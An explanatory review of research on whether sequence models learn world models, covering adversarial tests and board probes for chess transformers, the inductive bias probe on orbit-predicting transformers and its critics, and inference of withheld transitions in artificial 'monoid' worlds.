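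The standard objective is to predict the next token. The second is to match a distribution that gives equal probability to every square with a movable piece, and then to every square the chosen piece can reach. This trains the model on all the legal moves in a position, including those that nobody played. The other two objectives add a board probe to each of the first two and train it together with the model.

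Each opponent played 1,000 games against each model, starting from the first ten moves of different training games. The table gives each opponent's success rate against two of the models trained on next tokens.

| White's moves | 10 million random games | 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move opponent | 97% | 38–39% |
| Board-error opponent | 54% | 6% |
| Least-expected opponent | 52% | 7% |
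| Random opponent | 67% | 11% |
| Self-play baseline | 17% | 29% |

None of the 24 models is sound, and for most of them at least one opponent succeeded in nearly every game. Yet in unseen games from the same source as their training data, the two models in the table make legal moves 99.86% and 99.85% of the time. The illegal-move opponent still succeeded in 96% and 65% of games when these two models sampled from their four most likely tokens instead of always taking the top one.

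### Do random games teach the rules better?

In chess, the random opponent succeeded six times as often against the model trained on random games as against the one trained on human games. This seems to contradict Vafa and colleagues' finding that models trained on random moves recovered more of the environment in Othello and Manhattan.

Much of the contrast comes from how the test counts failures. Balogh and Jelasity also report how often each opponent forced an illegal move, how often the model wrongly ended the game, and how long the games lasted after the opening. The last column below shows the number of illegal moves divided by the number of replies the model made, assuming the model made half of all moves.

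| Training games | Random opponent succeeds | By an illegal move | By a wrong ending | Average moves | Illegal moves per 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4% | 60.9% | 25.1% | 79.0 | 15.4 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 82.3% | 72.4% | 3.5% | 65.4 | 22.1 |
| 10 million random | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 106.5 | 1.7 |
| 16 million human | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.4% | 50.4 | 1.9 |

The two large models make illegal moves at almost the same rate per reply. The model trained on random games has about twice as many chances to fail, probably because the other model plays to win and soon checkmates a random opponent. When the models are trained on 500,000 games each, the one trained on random games has the lower rate. This supports the older view only modestly, because a random opponent produces positions more like those in random training games.

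Illegal moves and wrong endings explain only 26 of the 67 percentage points for the model trained on 10 million random games. Many of the other failures probably occurred after move 150, beyond the longest training game, where many of the models suddenly become unreliable. The same problem distorts the results for models trained to match all the legal moves. The one trained on human positions makes legal moves 99.98% of the time in ordinary games, but the random opponent succeeded in 91% of its games against this model. Illegal moves account for only 15 of those 91 points. The model's training doesn't favor good moves, so its games are long, averaging 132 moves after the opening.

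Balogh and Jelasity take the collapse after move 150 as a sign that the models don't have an abstract representation of the board. A simpler explanation is that these networks learn a separate code for each position in the sequence, and training doesn't cover positions beyond the longest game. The team also trained 24 models with the LLaMA architecture, which encodes positions differently, and some could still make legal moves after move 150. But the LLaMA models were no sounder overall. The illegal-move opponent succeeded in 98% of games against the one trained on 10 million random games and in 66% against the one trained on human games.

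The illegal-move opponent can also more easily beat a model trained on random games. If 30 moves are legal and equally likely, even a perfect predictor gives each about 3%, so an illegal move needs only slightly more than that to become the model's top choice. A model of human play may put most of its probability on one or two good moves, so its top choice can be legal even if it is quite wrong about the other moves.

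To test how much the human-trained model depends on familiar positions, the team started games with random moves instead of human openings. After 60 random moves, the model made an illegal move in 86% of games against the illegal-move opponent, up from 38–39%, and in 50% against the random opponent, up from 11%. The model had seemed reliable partly because its own moves kept returning the game to familiar positions.

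*Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison of human and random play. Walker and Lyons trained models on 10 million human games to output the full position after every move, including details such as castling rights and the move number. The largest models, from four architectures, got 99.95% to 99.99% of positions exactly right in new human games. They got 96.6% to 99.0% right in random games cut to the same lengths as the human games, but only 61% to 81% in full-length random games. Full-length random games average 328 moves and the human games 69, so length seems to reduce accuracy more than strange positions do. Some of the errors in long games may have little to do with the pieces, because a position counts as wrong if any detail is wrong, and the move number reaches values that are rare in human play.

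These models' scores show that human games contain enough information to learn most of what random play requires. But the models learned from correct boards, so the scores don't measure what a model learns from moves alone.

In one Othello test, Yuan and Søgaard found that GPT-2 made errors 34.7% of the time after training on 20,000 championship games and 70.8% after training on 20,000 random ones, with each model tested on the kind of game it was trained on. The version of Othello-GPT that did so well on consistency was trained on over a hundred times as many games as the championship version. Random data may still teach the rules more completely when there is enough of it, but a small random dataset isn't a substitute for a large human one.

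### Is the decoded board used?

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models, the board state a probe can read has no causal effect on which move the model outputs. They give four main reasons.

First, the board-error opponent is weak. It made the probes much less accurate, but the models usually kept playing legal moves, and against the two models in the first results table it did worse than the random opponent. Second, when it forced an illegal move, that move was legal on the board the probe read in only 14% of cases for the model trained on 10 million random games and 19% for the one trained on human games. In the other cases, a wrong board from the probe can't explain the mistake.

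Third, training the probe together with the model made the probe's predictions of the board almost perfect on the large datasets but hardly improved soundness. Fourth, the team computed which small change to the last layer's activations would most improve the probe's prediction of the board, and which would most improve the model's prediction of the next token. The two changes were in nearly perpendicular directions, with cosine distances between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 means perpendicular.

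This appears to conflict with Karvonen's edits, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| | Karvonen | Balogh and Jelasity |
|---|---|---|
| Where the probe reads | Every layer | The last layer |
| Probe labels | Mine or yours | White or black |
| Accuracy on human games | 99.1–99.6% | 97.0%, or nearly 100% if trained with the model |
| Training data | Human games, one character at a time | Human, computer and random games, one square at a time |
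| Test | Remove a piece from the activations and check the moves | Play moves that mislead the probe, and compare gradients |

The choice of layer probably matters most. When Karvonen edited the 8-layer model one layer at a time, an edit at the fifth layer made 85.5% of moves legal on the edited board. An edit at the last layer made 42.5% legal, compared with 41.0% without any edit. A model's internal board can therefore control its moves in the middle layers but have almost no effect at the last. Chawla and colleagues explain a similar result in Othello. After the last layer, the network only converts its activations into scores for each token, so an edit there can change the conversion but can't redo the earlier computation that determined the move.

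This weakens the gradient result in particular. Directions that change the scores of moves don't have to resemble directions that describe pieces, even if earlier layers used the board to decide which moves were legal. Unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are also typically close to perpendicular, so the result is consistent with independence at the last layer but doesn't show it in earlier layers. The white and black labels may also have made the separately trained probes less accurate, as they did in Othello.

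The first two findings are harder to dismiss because they concern the models' moves. But a probe at the last layer may incorrectly decode what remains of a board that earlier layers represented accurately. The model may also represent the board correctly but misapply the rules, in which case its illegal move would be illegal on the decoded board too.

After Karvonen's edits, up to a tenth of moves were still illegal on the edited board. The edits also blurred the model's representation of where other pieces were, and they worked best when applied to several layers at a specially chosen strength. Karvonen edited only models trained on human games, so nobody knows whether the edits would work on the models trained on random chess games or on distributions of legal moves.

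Researchers could test this directly by editing the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's models. All 48 models are public in Hugging Face's *chess-models* collection, along with 24 board probes, but researchers would have to train new probes for the middle layers. If removing a piece from the board representation in those layers changed the moves, as it did for Karvonen, that would mean the models use the representation and the last layer was too late to probe for it.

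### What a counterexample proves

One legal game that ends in an illegal reply is enough to disprove soundness, and anyone can check it with a chess program. Failing to find such a game is much weaker evidence that a model is sound. The human-trained model looked robust against four of the five opponents until the team changed the openings. Changing the illegal-move opponent to maximise the total probability of illegal replies, instead of the largest single one, raised its success rate against this model from 38–39% to 48%.

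These success rates don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the strongest opponent reads the model's probabilities before every move, which a normal opponent can't do, and has dozens of turns to find a weakness. In new human games, where nobody is trying to make the model fail, the same model's top choice is illegal about once in 670 moves. Those games average about 70 moves, so if the errors were independent, roughly one game in ten would contain a position where the model's top choice would be illegal.

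Some of the counterexamples may show the model correctly imitating players who end games early, rather than making errors about the board. In the self-play baseline, the human-trained model failed in 29% of games, with wrong endings in 21% and illegal moves in only 3%. About 70% of its training games stop early because a player resigned, ran out of time or agreed to a draw. Random games have no resignations, so a wrong ending there is a real mistake. Such endings account for about half of the 97% success rate against the model trained on 10 million random games.

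If a model tries to move from an empty square, or moves its opponent's piece, it has probably lost track of the board. Two other kinds of error, which were always among the most common, are harder to interpret. In one, the model chose a piece that couldn't legally move, perhaps because it was blocked or because the king was in check. The other included jumping over pieces and moving the king next to the enemy king. As with illegal moves in Othello, the model could have made these errors because it had the board wrong or because it misapplied the rules.

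## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves around the Sun in an ellipse, and his rules predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from laws of motion and gravity that also apply to tides and falling objects, which Kepler's rules don't cover. Vafa and colleagues based a test on this history in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). A foundation model is trained on a large body of data and then adapted to other tasks. The researchers trained a transformer to predict orbits and checked whether it had also learned Newton's mechanics.

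The inductive bias probe examines how a model learns something new, whereas the Manhattan and chess tests examined the behaviour of a finished model. A few examples never determine the answers for all other cases, so every learner has to fill in the rest, and its inductive bias is the way it tends to do so. A learner that relies on an accurate world model should fill in the answers according to each case's state.

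### Random labels for states

For a world with a finite list of states, the probe has four steps.

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled examples.
3. Record its answers for other histories.
4. Start again from the original model with new labels, 100 times in all.

Since the labels are random, a state that never appears among the examples has no correct answer. The probe therefore ignores accuracy and compares the model's answers with each other. Let D be one set of labelled examples, m_D the model after fine-tuning on it, and φ(X) the true state after history X. Let 1(a, b) be 1 if a and b are equal and 0 otherwise. The two scores, one for respecting state and one for distinguishing state, are

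R-IB = E[ 1(m_D(X), m_D(X′)) | φ(X) = φ(X′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m_D(X), m_D(X′)) | φ(X) ≠ φ(X′) ]

where E is the average over pairs of histories and over sets of labels. R-IB is the share of same-state pairs that get the same answer, and D-IB is the share of different-state pairs that get different answers.

Four walks start from room 0 in the ring of four rooms. Walks A ("right") and B ("left, left, left") end in room 1, and walks C ("right, right") and D ("left, left") end in room 2. Suppose four fine-tuned copies, one for each way of labelling rooms 1 and 2, answer as follows.

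| Label of room 1 | Label of room 2 | Walk A | Walk B | Walk C | Walk D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model treats walk D as if it ended in room 1. A and B agree in all four rows, but C and D agree in only two, so R-IB is 6/8, or 0.75. The answers differ in four of the 16 comparisons between a walk to room 1 and a walk to room 2, so D-IB is 0.25.

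A perfect model would score 1 on R-IB but only 0.5 on D-IB, because two different rooms get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. This could be done by doubling D-IB and stretching R-IB's range of 0.5 to 1 so that it runs from 0 to 1. Both scores in the example would then be 0.5. A model that always gives the same answer would score 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB, and one that answers at random would score the reverse. The two scores therefore need to be read together, as do those for compression and distinction of histories in Manhattan.

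### A transformer that predicts orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. They left out gravity between the planets, so every orbit was an ellipse. They recorded each system as a sequence of positions, spaced either a week or six months apart. The coordinates ran from −50 to 50 AU, where 1 AU is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun. The team divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 bins about two million kilometres wide and made each bin a token.

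They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on these sequences, totaling 20 billion tokens. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position, and it was still about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

In Newton's mechanics, the state of a planet and its star consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity. In a plane, that makes six numbers. Because they vary continuously, two orbits almost never have exactly the same state, so the team adapted the probe. Each of 100 small tasks used a different weighted sum of the six numbers as its label. After fine-tuning a copy on each task, the team measured how far apart its answers were for two inputs:

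d(X, X′) = E[ (m_D(X) − m_D(X′))² ]

The researchers compared these distances with those of an oracle, a simple learner given the true Newtonian state. The distances would match if the transformer also extrapolated from that state, but they did not. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states, and its answers often differed when the states were nearly identical.

### Asking for the force

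The next test asked for a specific quantity. By Newton's law, the gravitational force between a star and a planet with masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r is

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. The team fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system as an arrow with a direction and a length, using 1% of the true forces as examples. They scaled the arrows so that each planet's longest had length 1. Most of these planets have nearly circular orbits, so the right answer is close to an arrow of constant length that always points at the Sun. The transformer's arrows were nevertheless poor. An oracle that looked up the two labelled points with the most similar true states predicted the forces well from equally few examples.

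The team fine-tuned the transformer on the size of the force in thousands of two-body systems to find out what law the predictions followed. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so the force on it can't be calculated from positions alone. The team therefore included two labelled points from every test system, which are enough to calculate Gm₁m₂ for that system and leave only the distance to account for.

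They then ran a symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The formulas could use addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines. They repeated the search on five random samples of 1,000 predictions, and they call each sample a galaxy.

| Sample | Formula for the predicted force |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
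| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The same search on the oracle's predictions returned m₁m₂/r² all five times. The method could therefore recover Newton's law, but the transformer's predictions didn't follow it.

Most likely, no short formula fits the transformer's predictions. Vafa and colleagues make the stronger claim that the transformer extrapolates as if it used a different law for each sample. But all five samples come from the predictions of one fine-tuned model on one test set, so a single function produced them all. If that function had a short formula, the search should have found it more than once. The formulas for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 also take the cosine of a number between −1 and 1, so their values only range from 0.54 to 1, while the planets' masses alone vary by a factor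 of 10,000.

The team also checked whether the original data made the problem too hard. They trained a new transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move and their paths reveal the masses. They again gave it two labelled points per system. The probe's results were still poor, and the regression returned m₁/exp(r).

### The same question for chatbots

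In a small experiment reported in an appendix, the team tested three general-purpose language models from 2025 that newer models have since replaced (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun at the origin and gave the size of the force at ten of them. The team called these values "outcomes", without mentioning force, and asked the models for the values at the other positions.

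Anyone who guesses Newton's law needs only one example to predict the outcome at another position. In the published prompt, the outcome at position (−26.06, −7.01) is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying it by the squared distance from the sun, 728.3, gives a constant of 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5. Dividing the constant by that distance shows that the outcome should be about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

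Most of the models' answers were poor. In an earlier version of the paper, Vafa and colleagues report that symbolic regression found the formula m₁ for o3 and Gemini, and 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude. These formulas leave out distance, and masses don't change within a solar system, so they describe only how the answers differed between systems. With just five systems, they are weak evidence about anything else. The experiment also tested whether the models would recognise an unnamed quantity as a force, which is different from knowing the law.

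*Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Pretrained language models given a physical system's trajectory in their prompt predicted it better as the prompt grew longer, and their activations came to correlate with the system's energy. This suggests that the energy can be read from the activations, but not that the models use it to make their predictions.

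### Five architectures on a line and an Othello board

Vafa and colleagues also ran the probe on two worlds with a finite number of states. In the line world, a walker starts at one end of a row of up to five positions and can step left, step right or stay put, but can't leave the row. The other world was Othello, with 20 million training games.

The researchers tested transformers and four architectures that, unlike transformers, read a sequence in order and keep a running summary of fixed size: recurrent networks (RNNs), LSTMs, Mamba and Mamba-2. After training, every model's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the line and at least 99.2% of the time in Othello.

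For Othello, the team used 210 openings that contain the same ten moves in different orders, along with the shorter sequences that begin them. After ten moves, the openings all fill the same squares, so a model couldn't identify the board just from which squares were full. The table shows each score first for an untrained network, which learned the labels from scratch, and then for the pretrained one. The line has five positions.

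| Architecture | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

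On the line, pretraining made every model's answers more consistent for histories with the same state, but the transformer scored lowest of the five. All the models did better when the line had fewer positions.

In Othello, pretraining lowered the score for telling states apart (D-IB) in every architecture. It raised the consistency score (R-IB) in four of them, but the transformer's stayed at about 0.70 while its D-IB fell from 0.84 to 0.62. By these measures, pretraining on Othello made the transformer worse at learning labels for boards.

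That is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. The team fine-tuned the models to answer three ordinary questions about the board, and pretraining improved the transformer's accuracy on all three. It rose from 75.4% to 95.6% on which colour has more discs, from 85.5% to 96.5% on whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and from 96.7% to 99.6% on a question about Black's discs along the edges.

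The random labels may explain the difference. Two boards that differ by one disc usually have the same majority colour, so a network that treats similar boards alike will quickly learn to predict that colour. Under random labels, the two boards are as likely to have different labels as any other pair, so treating them alike lowers D-IB. Pretraining may have made the network represent similar boards more similarly, which would help it with real questions but lower its D-IB.

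Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores did better on the three questions, but the ratio they use to combine the scores, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), correlates negatively with accuracy. They give the correlations as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without a sign. The published scores for the ten networks yield the same values with a minus sign, apart from small rounding differences. Arbitrary answers raise the ratio, and the untrained RNN has by far the highest because its D-IB is 0.99. R-IB alone correlates positively with accuracy, at roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

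The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 labelled examples instead of 100, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 for R-IB and 0.36 for D-IB. With 500 examples, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. The probe is therefore better for comparing models under the same conditions than for measuring how much of a world model a single model has.

### Just enough of the board

If the models don't generalise by the full state, they might generalise by something simpler. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group states by which next moves are legal, since that is what their original training rewarded.

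To test this, they took models pretrained on a million Othello games and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The models often got some discs wrong, but they recovered enough of the board that the legal moves on the predicted board frequently matched those on the true one.

The team then split D-IB into two scores, one for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and one for pairs with different legal moves. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 on the first and 0.63 on the second. All five architectures scored lower on the first in both worlds. On the line, for example, the three middle positions allow the same moves, and the models separated them from each other less well than other pairs.

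Part of the gap may have a simpler cause, because a model that confused similar states would produce the same kind of gap. The three middle positions are close together, at an average distance of 1.3 steps, compared with 2.3 for the other pairs. Othello boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways too. The models also don't ignore everything except legal moves, since a score of 0.46 means that they still often distinguish boards with the same legal moves.

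### The reply: Kepler instead of Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues proposed an explanation for the failure on orbits and a way to fix it. Each coordinate token's list of numbers, called its embedding, starts out random, so the embeddings of two neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than those of bins on opposite sides of the solar system. The model has to learn from the data which positions are close together.

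Liu and colleagues tested how well the released model had learned the bins' positions by training a linear probe to read each bin's coordinate from its embedding. The probe's R² was about 0.86. If all the bins count equally, that means a typical error of about 11 AU, which is more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. A circular orbit plotted from the probe's readings appeared as four blurred clusters. Liu and colleagues argue that without reliable distances, the model can't compute a force that depends on distance.

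The damage may be less severe than this suggests. The same model predicts the next position with an R² above 0.9999, so it must represent position precisely somewhere. The information could be in a form that a linear probe misses, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, or it could be in later layers.

In experiments with simple waves, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of training tokens, N, and the number of bins, V:

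1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / N^1.15

Halving the number of bins cut the unexplained variance by a factor of about 2.5, and doubling the data cut it by a factor of about 2.2. Making the embeddings longer than about eight numbers hardly helped.

The alternative to tokens is to give the model the coordinates themselves. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to errors that build up when a model predicts from its own earlier predictions. Small mistakes soon sent the simulated planet into the sun or off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to predict from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every amount of training data they tried.

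### Two positions or a hundred

More accurate predictions still didn't lead the model to Newton's law. For that, Liu and colleagues also had to restrict how far back it could look. For a short time step Δt and a sun at the origin, Newton's law gives approximately

r_{t+1} = 2r_t − r_{t−1} − GM Δt² r_t / |r_t|³

where r_t is the planet's position at step t and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends its path towards the sun. The formula needs only the last two positions. A model that sees just those two has to work out how the path bends, which amounts to computing the force. With a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse and follow the curve.

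The team trained models with different windows and used linear probes to look for the force and for the quantities that describe the ellipse: its length, its width, and a vector that gives its orientation and elongation. The table shows the approximate R² at the best layer.

| Positions the model can see | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

As the window grew, the probes read the ellipse more accurately and the force less accurately. Models with longer windows also predicted future positions better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which affects a curve fitted to many points less than it affects a force computed from two.

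They call the model with the short window Newtonian and the one with the long window Keplerian. These names overstate the difference, since both sets of quantities can be read fairly well from both models. The paper also doesn't address a weakness in the force result. Rearranging the formula above gives the bending term as r_{t+1} − 2r_t + r_{t−1}, up to sign. If a layer contains the two input positions and a correct prediction of the next one, a linear probe can get the components of the force by adding and subtracting these positions, however the network made its prediction. Including the model's predicted position in the probe floor would show how much of the 0.999 is due to this.

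### What the two papers disagree about

The second paper studies a different problem, so it doesn't overturn the first. Its orbits all have one planet, the same short time step and a sun of the same mass, whereas the star's mass varied tenfold in the original data. A window of two positions would not be enough for the original data, because two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly its star pulls on it.

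The six-month intervals would also make it hard to predict a close-in planet's position step by step from the force at each observation. A planet 0.3 AU from a Sun-like star completes an orbit in about 60 days, so it goes around three times between observations. Predicting its next position requires knowing the ellipse and the timing of the orbit.

The tests also differ between the papers. Liu and colleagues read quantities from the activations of their own models, but they neither fine-tuned those models to predict forces nor ran the inductive bias probe on them. In the original model, they probed only the embeddings. Their results make it plausible, but don't establish, that the original model had learned something like Kepler's ellipses.

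If the model had stored orbits as ellipses, the probe could have penalised it for using the wrong coordinates. For a sun of known mass, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on that ellipse, and vice versa, so the two descriptions contain the same information. In a world with finitely many states, the probe would score both the same, because the score depends only on which histories lead to the same state. In the orbit version, however, the labels are weighted sums of masses, positions and velocities. A model that stores ellipses would have to learn a complicated nonlinear function to predict them, from only 100 examples.

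A model that fails a test for Newton's mechanics may have learned another valid theory of the same data. Planets don't attract each other in these simulations, so Kepler's ellipses describe their orbits exactly, and nothing in the training favours forces over ellipses. A poor score shows that the model doesn't readily extrapolate according to Newton's mechanics. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test a world model that the experimenter specifies in advance.

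The result still matters to anyone who hopes to get new science from such a model. Unlike Kepler's rules for planets, Newton's laws can predict the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine. A model that has learned only ellipses would predict planets accurately but be of little help with the spacecraft.

### What fine-tuning can reveal

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so testing the fine-tuned model does not directly test the original. Vafa and colleagues accept this because they define a foundation model as a learning procedure that takes in a small dataset and returns a predictor. That procedure is the right thing to measure for someone who plans to adapt a model to new tasks. If the pretrained model learns from a few examples what an untrained one can't, pretraining has given it something useful, as with the three questions about the Othello board.

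Failure on a fine-tuning test is harder to interpret. The original model may lack the information, or it may store it in a form that takes more work to convert into the answer. For example, a model that stores orbits as ellipses would still have to calculate the force. Fine-tuning may also overwrite the relevant information or teach the model a shortcut that fits the few labels without using the state.

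*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning overwrote what the model had learned about the force. It repeats the force test on our solar system and compares fine-tuning with a probe that leaves the model unchanged. For the inner planets, the fine-tuned model's predictions had almost no correlation with the true forces, while the probe's correlation was above 0.85. Venus and Uranus were exceptions, where the probe also did poorly.

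This shows that fine-tuning can fail even when the answer can be read from the original model, but it is weaker evidence that the original model contained Newton's law. On a nearly circular orbit, the force vector is almost exactly the planet's position vector, reversed and rescaled. A probe that reads a planet's position can therefore get most of that planet's forces right even if the model doesn't encode the law of gravity.

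In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) got a different result on more varied orbits. They trained a similar transformer, also with 7,000 bins per coordinate, but on only 100,000 solar systems. They then froze several variants of the model and trained linear probes to read a planet's acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. On 100 new systems, the error was about 99% of the error from always predicting zero, so freezing the weights was not enough to make the force readable in this test, at least with a linear probe.

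Fine-tuning did only moderately better in their experiments. After training on 25 forces per orbit, the standard model's predicted force directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 with the true directions, where 1 is perfect. The best variant, which was also trained to predict how its own activations change as a planet moves, reached 0.54.

Christou and colleagues also found that a model that forecasts orbits better does not necessarily predict forces better. Training the model to predict angular momentum, a quantity that stays constant along an orbit, cut its average forecasting error across five training runs from 0.86 to 0.14 squared AU. Fine-tuning this variant on forces gave mixed results.

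None of these papers reports editing a model's internal representation of the force or the ellipse and checking whether the planet's predicted path changes to match. The Othello and chess experiments made this kind of edit to the represented board, and the same method would show which description the orbit models use. Experimenters could also test behaviour alone, by giving a simulated planet a sudden push and having the model predict its next few positions. A model that computes forces should predict the new orbit as soon as its input includes the new velocity, while one that fits an ellipse to a hundred past positions should keep erring towards the old orbit until its input includes enough new positions.

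## Artificial worlds: can a model infer transitions it was never shown?

The orbit models may have failed the force test because they had learned ellipses, which fit the same data equally well. Tests in artificial worlds are less ambiguous because the designers choose the rules and know every transition. They can withhold some transitions and check whether a model infers them, as with the missing move in the four-room ring. Detkov and Thomson did this in September 2026 with worlds of about a thousand states.

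### One rule per world

Like the ring, each world has numbered states and a few actions that are always allowed. The paper calls these monoid worlds, after the mathematical name for a system of operations that can be performed in sequence. Most have 1,024 states, and their transitions are random apart from one rule. In an inverse world, for example, "left" leads from each state to a randomly chosen one, with no two states sharing a destination, and "right" always leads back.

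A rule is an equation between two sequences of actions that lead to the same state, whatever the starting state. In the table, AB means A followed by B, and 1 means ending in the starting state.

| Rule | Equation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | AB = BA = 1 | Left undoes right |
| Commutativity | AB = BA | Forward then right leads to the same place as right then forward |
| Composition | AB = C | A mother's father is a maternal grandfather |
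| Periodicity | Aᵏ = 1 | Four quarter turns lead back to the start |
| Copy | A = B | Two names for one action |

A random world can satisfy extra rules by chance, so the team compared all pairs of sequences with up to eight actions in total and discarded any world with an unwanted equation.

They also withheld a transition only if the rule and the shown transitions entail it. If they had withheld both (5, left, 9) and (9, right, 5) from an inverse world, a model that had learned the rule perfectly could infer that the two answers must match, but it would still have to guess them. A wrong answer therefore wouldn't show whether the model had learned the rule.

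For example, in part of a world where forward (F) and right (R) commute, states 1, 2 and 3 lie in a row, and states 4, 5 and 6 lie in the row ahead. The model receives only the state numbers. The training data include (1, R, 2), (2, R, 3), (4, R, 5), (5, R, 6) and (1, F, 4), but omit the moves forward from 2 and 3. From state 1, forward then right leads to 4 and then to 5. Because the moves commute, right then forward must also end at 5. Right leads from 1 to 2, so forward must lead from 2 to 5.

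This answer follows from the shown transitions only if commutativity holds, and the model has to infer that rule from the hundreds of other places where both routes appear. A model that treats state 2 as an exception makes no logical mistake, so the test measures both whether a model generalises from a regularity and whether it can work out its consequences.

### The same paths with the middle hidden

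Detkov and Thomson trained models on short paths that use only shown transitions, and compared two ways of presenting them. In next-state training, the model sees every state that the path has reached so far. In compositional training, it sees only the starting state and the actions. For the path from 1 to 2 to 3, the two methods differ in a single input:

| Target | Input in next-state training | Input in compositional training |
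|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, R | 1, R |
| 3 | 1, R, 2, R | 1, R, R |

With next-state training, the latest state and action always determine the answer, so a table of transitions is enough. Compositional training requires the model to compute state 2 itself before applying R to it. Despite its name, compositional training doesn't depend on the composition rule, and the team used it in every world.

The idea goes back to Guu, Miller and Liang (2015), in *Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space*, who worked with databases of facts such as "Tad Lincoln's parent is Abraham Lincoln". In one of their models, each entity s has a list of numbers x_s and each relation r has a matrix W_r. The model scores t as an answer to a question with several steps by

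x_sᵀ W_{r₁} W_{r₂} … W_{rₖ} x_t

Trained on single facts from the Freebase database, this model did no better than chance on multi-step questions, even when the training data contained every fact needed. The correct answer outranked 49.3% of the wrong ones on average, where chance is 50%. Training on whole paths raised this to 82.1%. Path training usually also improved the models' predictions of missing single facts, but those facts did not always follow from the ones in the training data.

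### Perfect on what it saw, chance on the rest

Detkov and Thomson trained a transformer, two recurrent networks (an LSTM and a GRU) and a state-space model (the family that includes Mamba) on 95% of the transitions, using paths of two actions. The models learned these transitions under both next-state and compositional training. On the other 5%, models given next-state training did no better than chance on any rule except copy. Models given compositional training averaged 96% on the inverse, commutativity and composition rules and reached 100% on copy, but failed on periodicity.

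In the inverse world, the next-state transformers got 0.4% of withheld transitions right, or about two in 500 over five training runs. They could have scored 2% by guessing after elimination, without knowing that left undoes right. No two states share a destination, so with 5% of the moves missing, elimination leaves about 51 candidates for each answer. The models apparently didn't use even that regularity. Compositional training scored at least 93% in this world, far more than elimination can explain.

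The next-state transformer's accuracy on withheld transitions never exceeded 0.4%, even when the team enlarged it from 0.33 million to 5.6 million parameters, then enlarged the world from 1,024 to 8,192 states, and then trained for up to 300,000 steps, twice the usual number. A compositional model with the largest network and world scored 97%.

When next-state models answered wrongly, they often gave the state that a different action leads to. Asked where forward leads from state 2, for example, a model would often answer 3, which is where right leads. Across the architectures and the four non-trivial rules, these errors made up 64% of wrong answers under next-state training (90% for LSTMs), compared with 36% for compositional models. The next-state models behaved as if two actions were the same, although the training data contradict this at almost every state. At least for the missing entries,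 they seem to have learned which states go together but not what distinguishes the actions.

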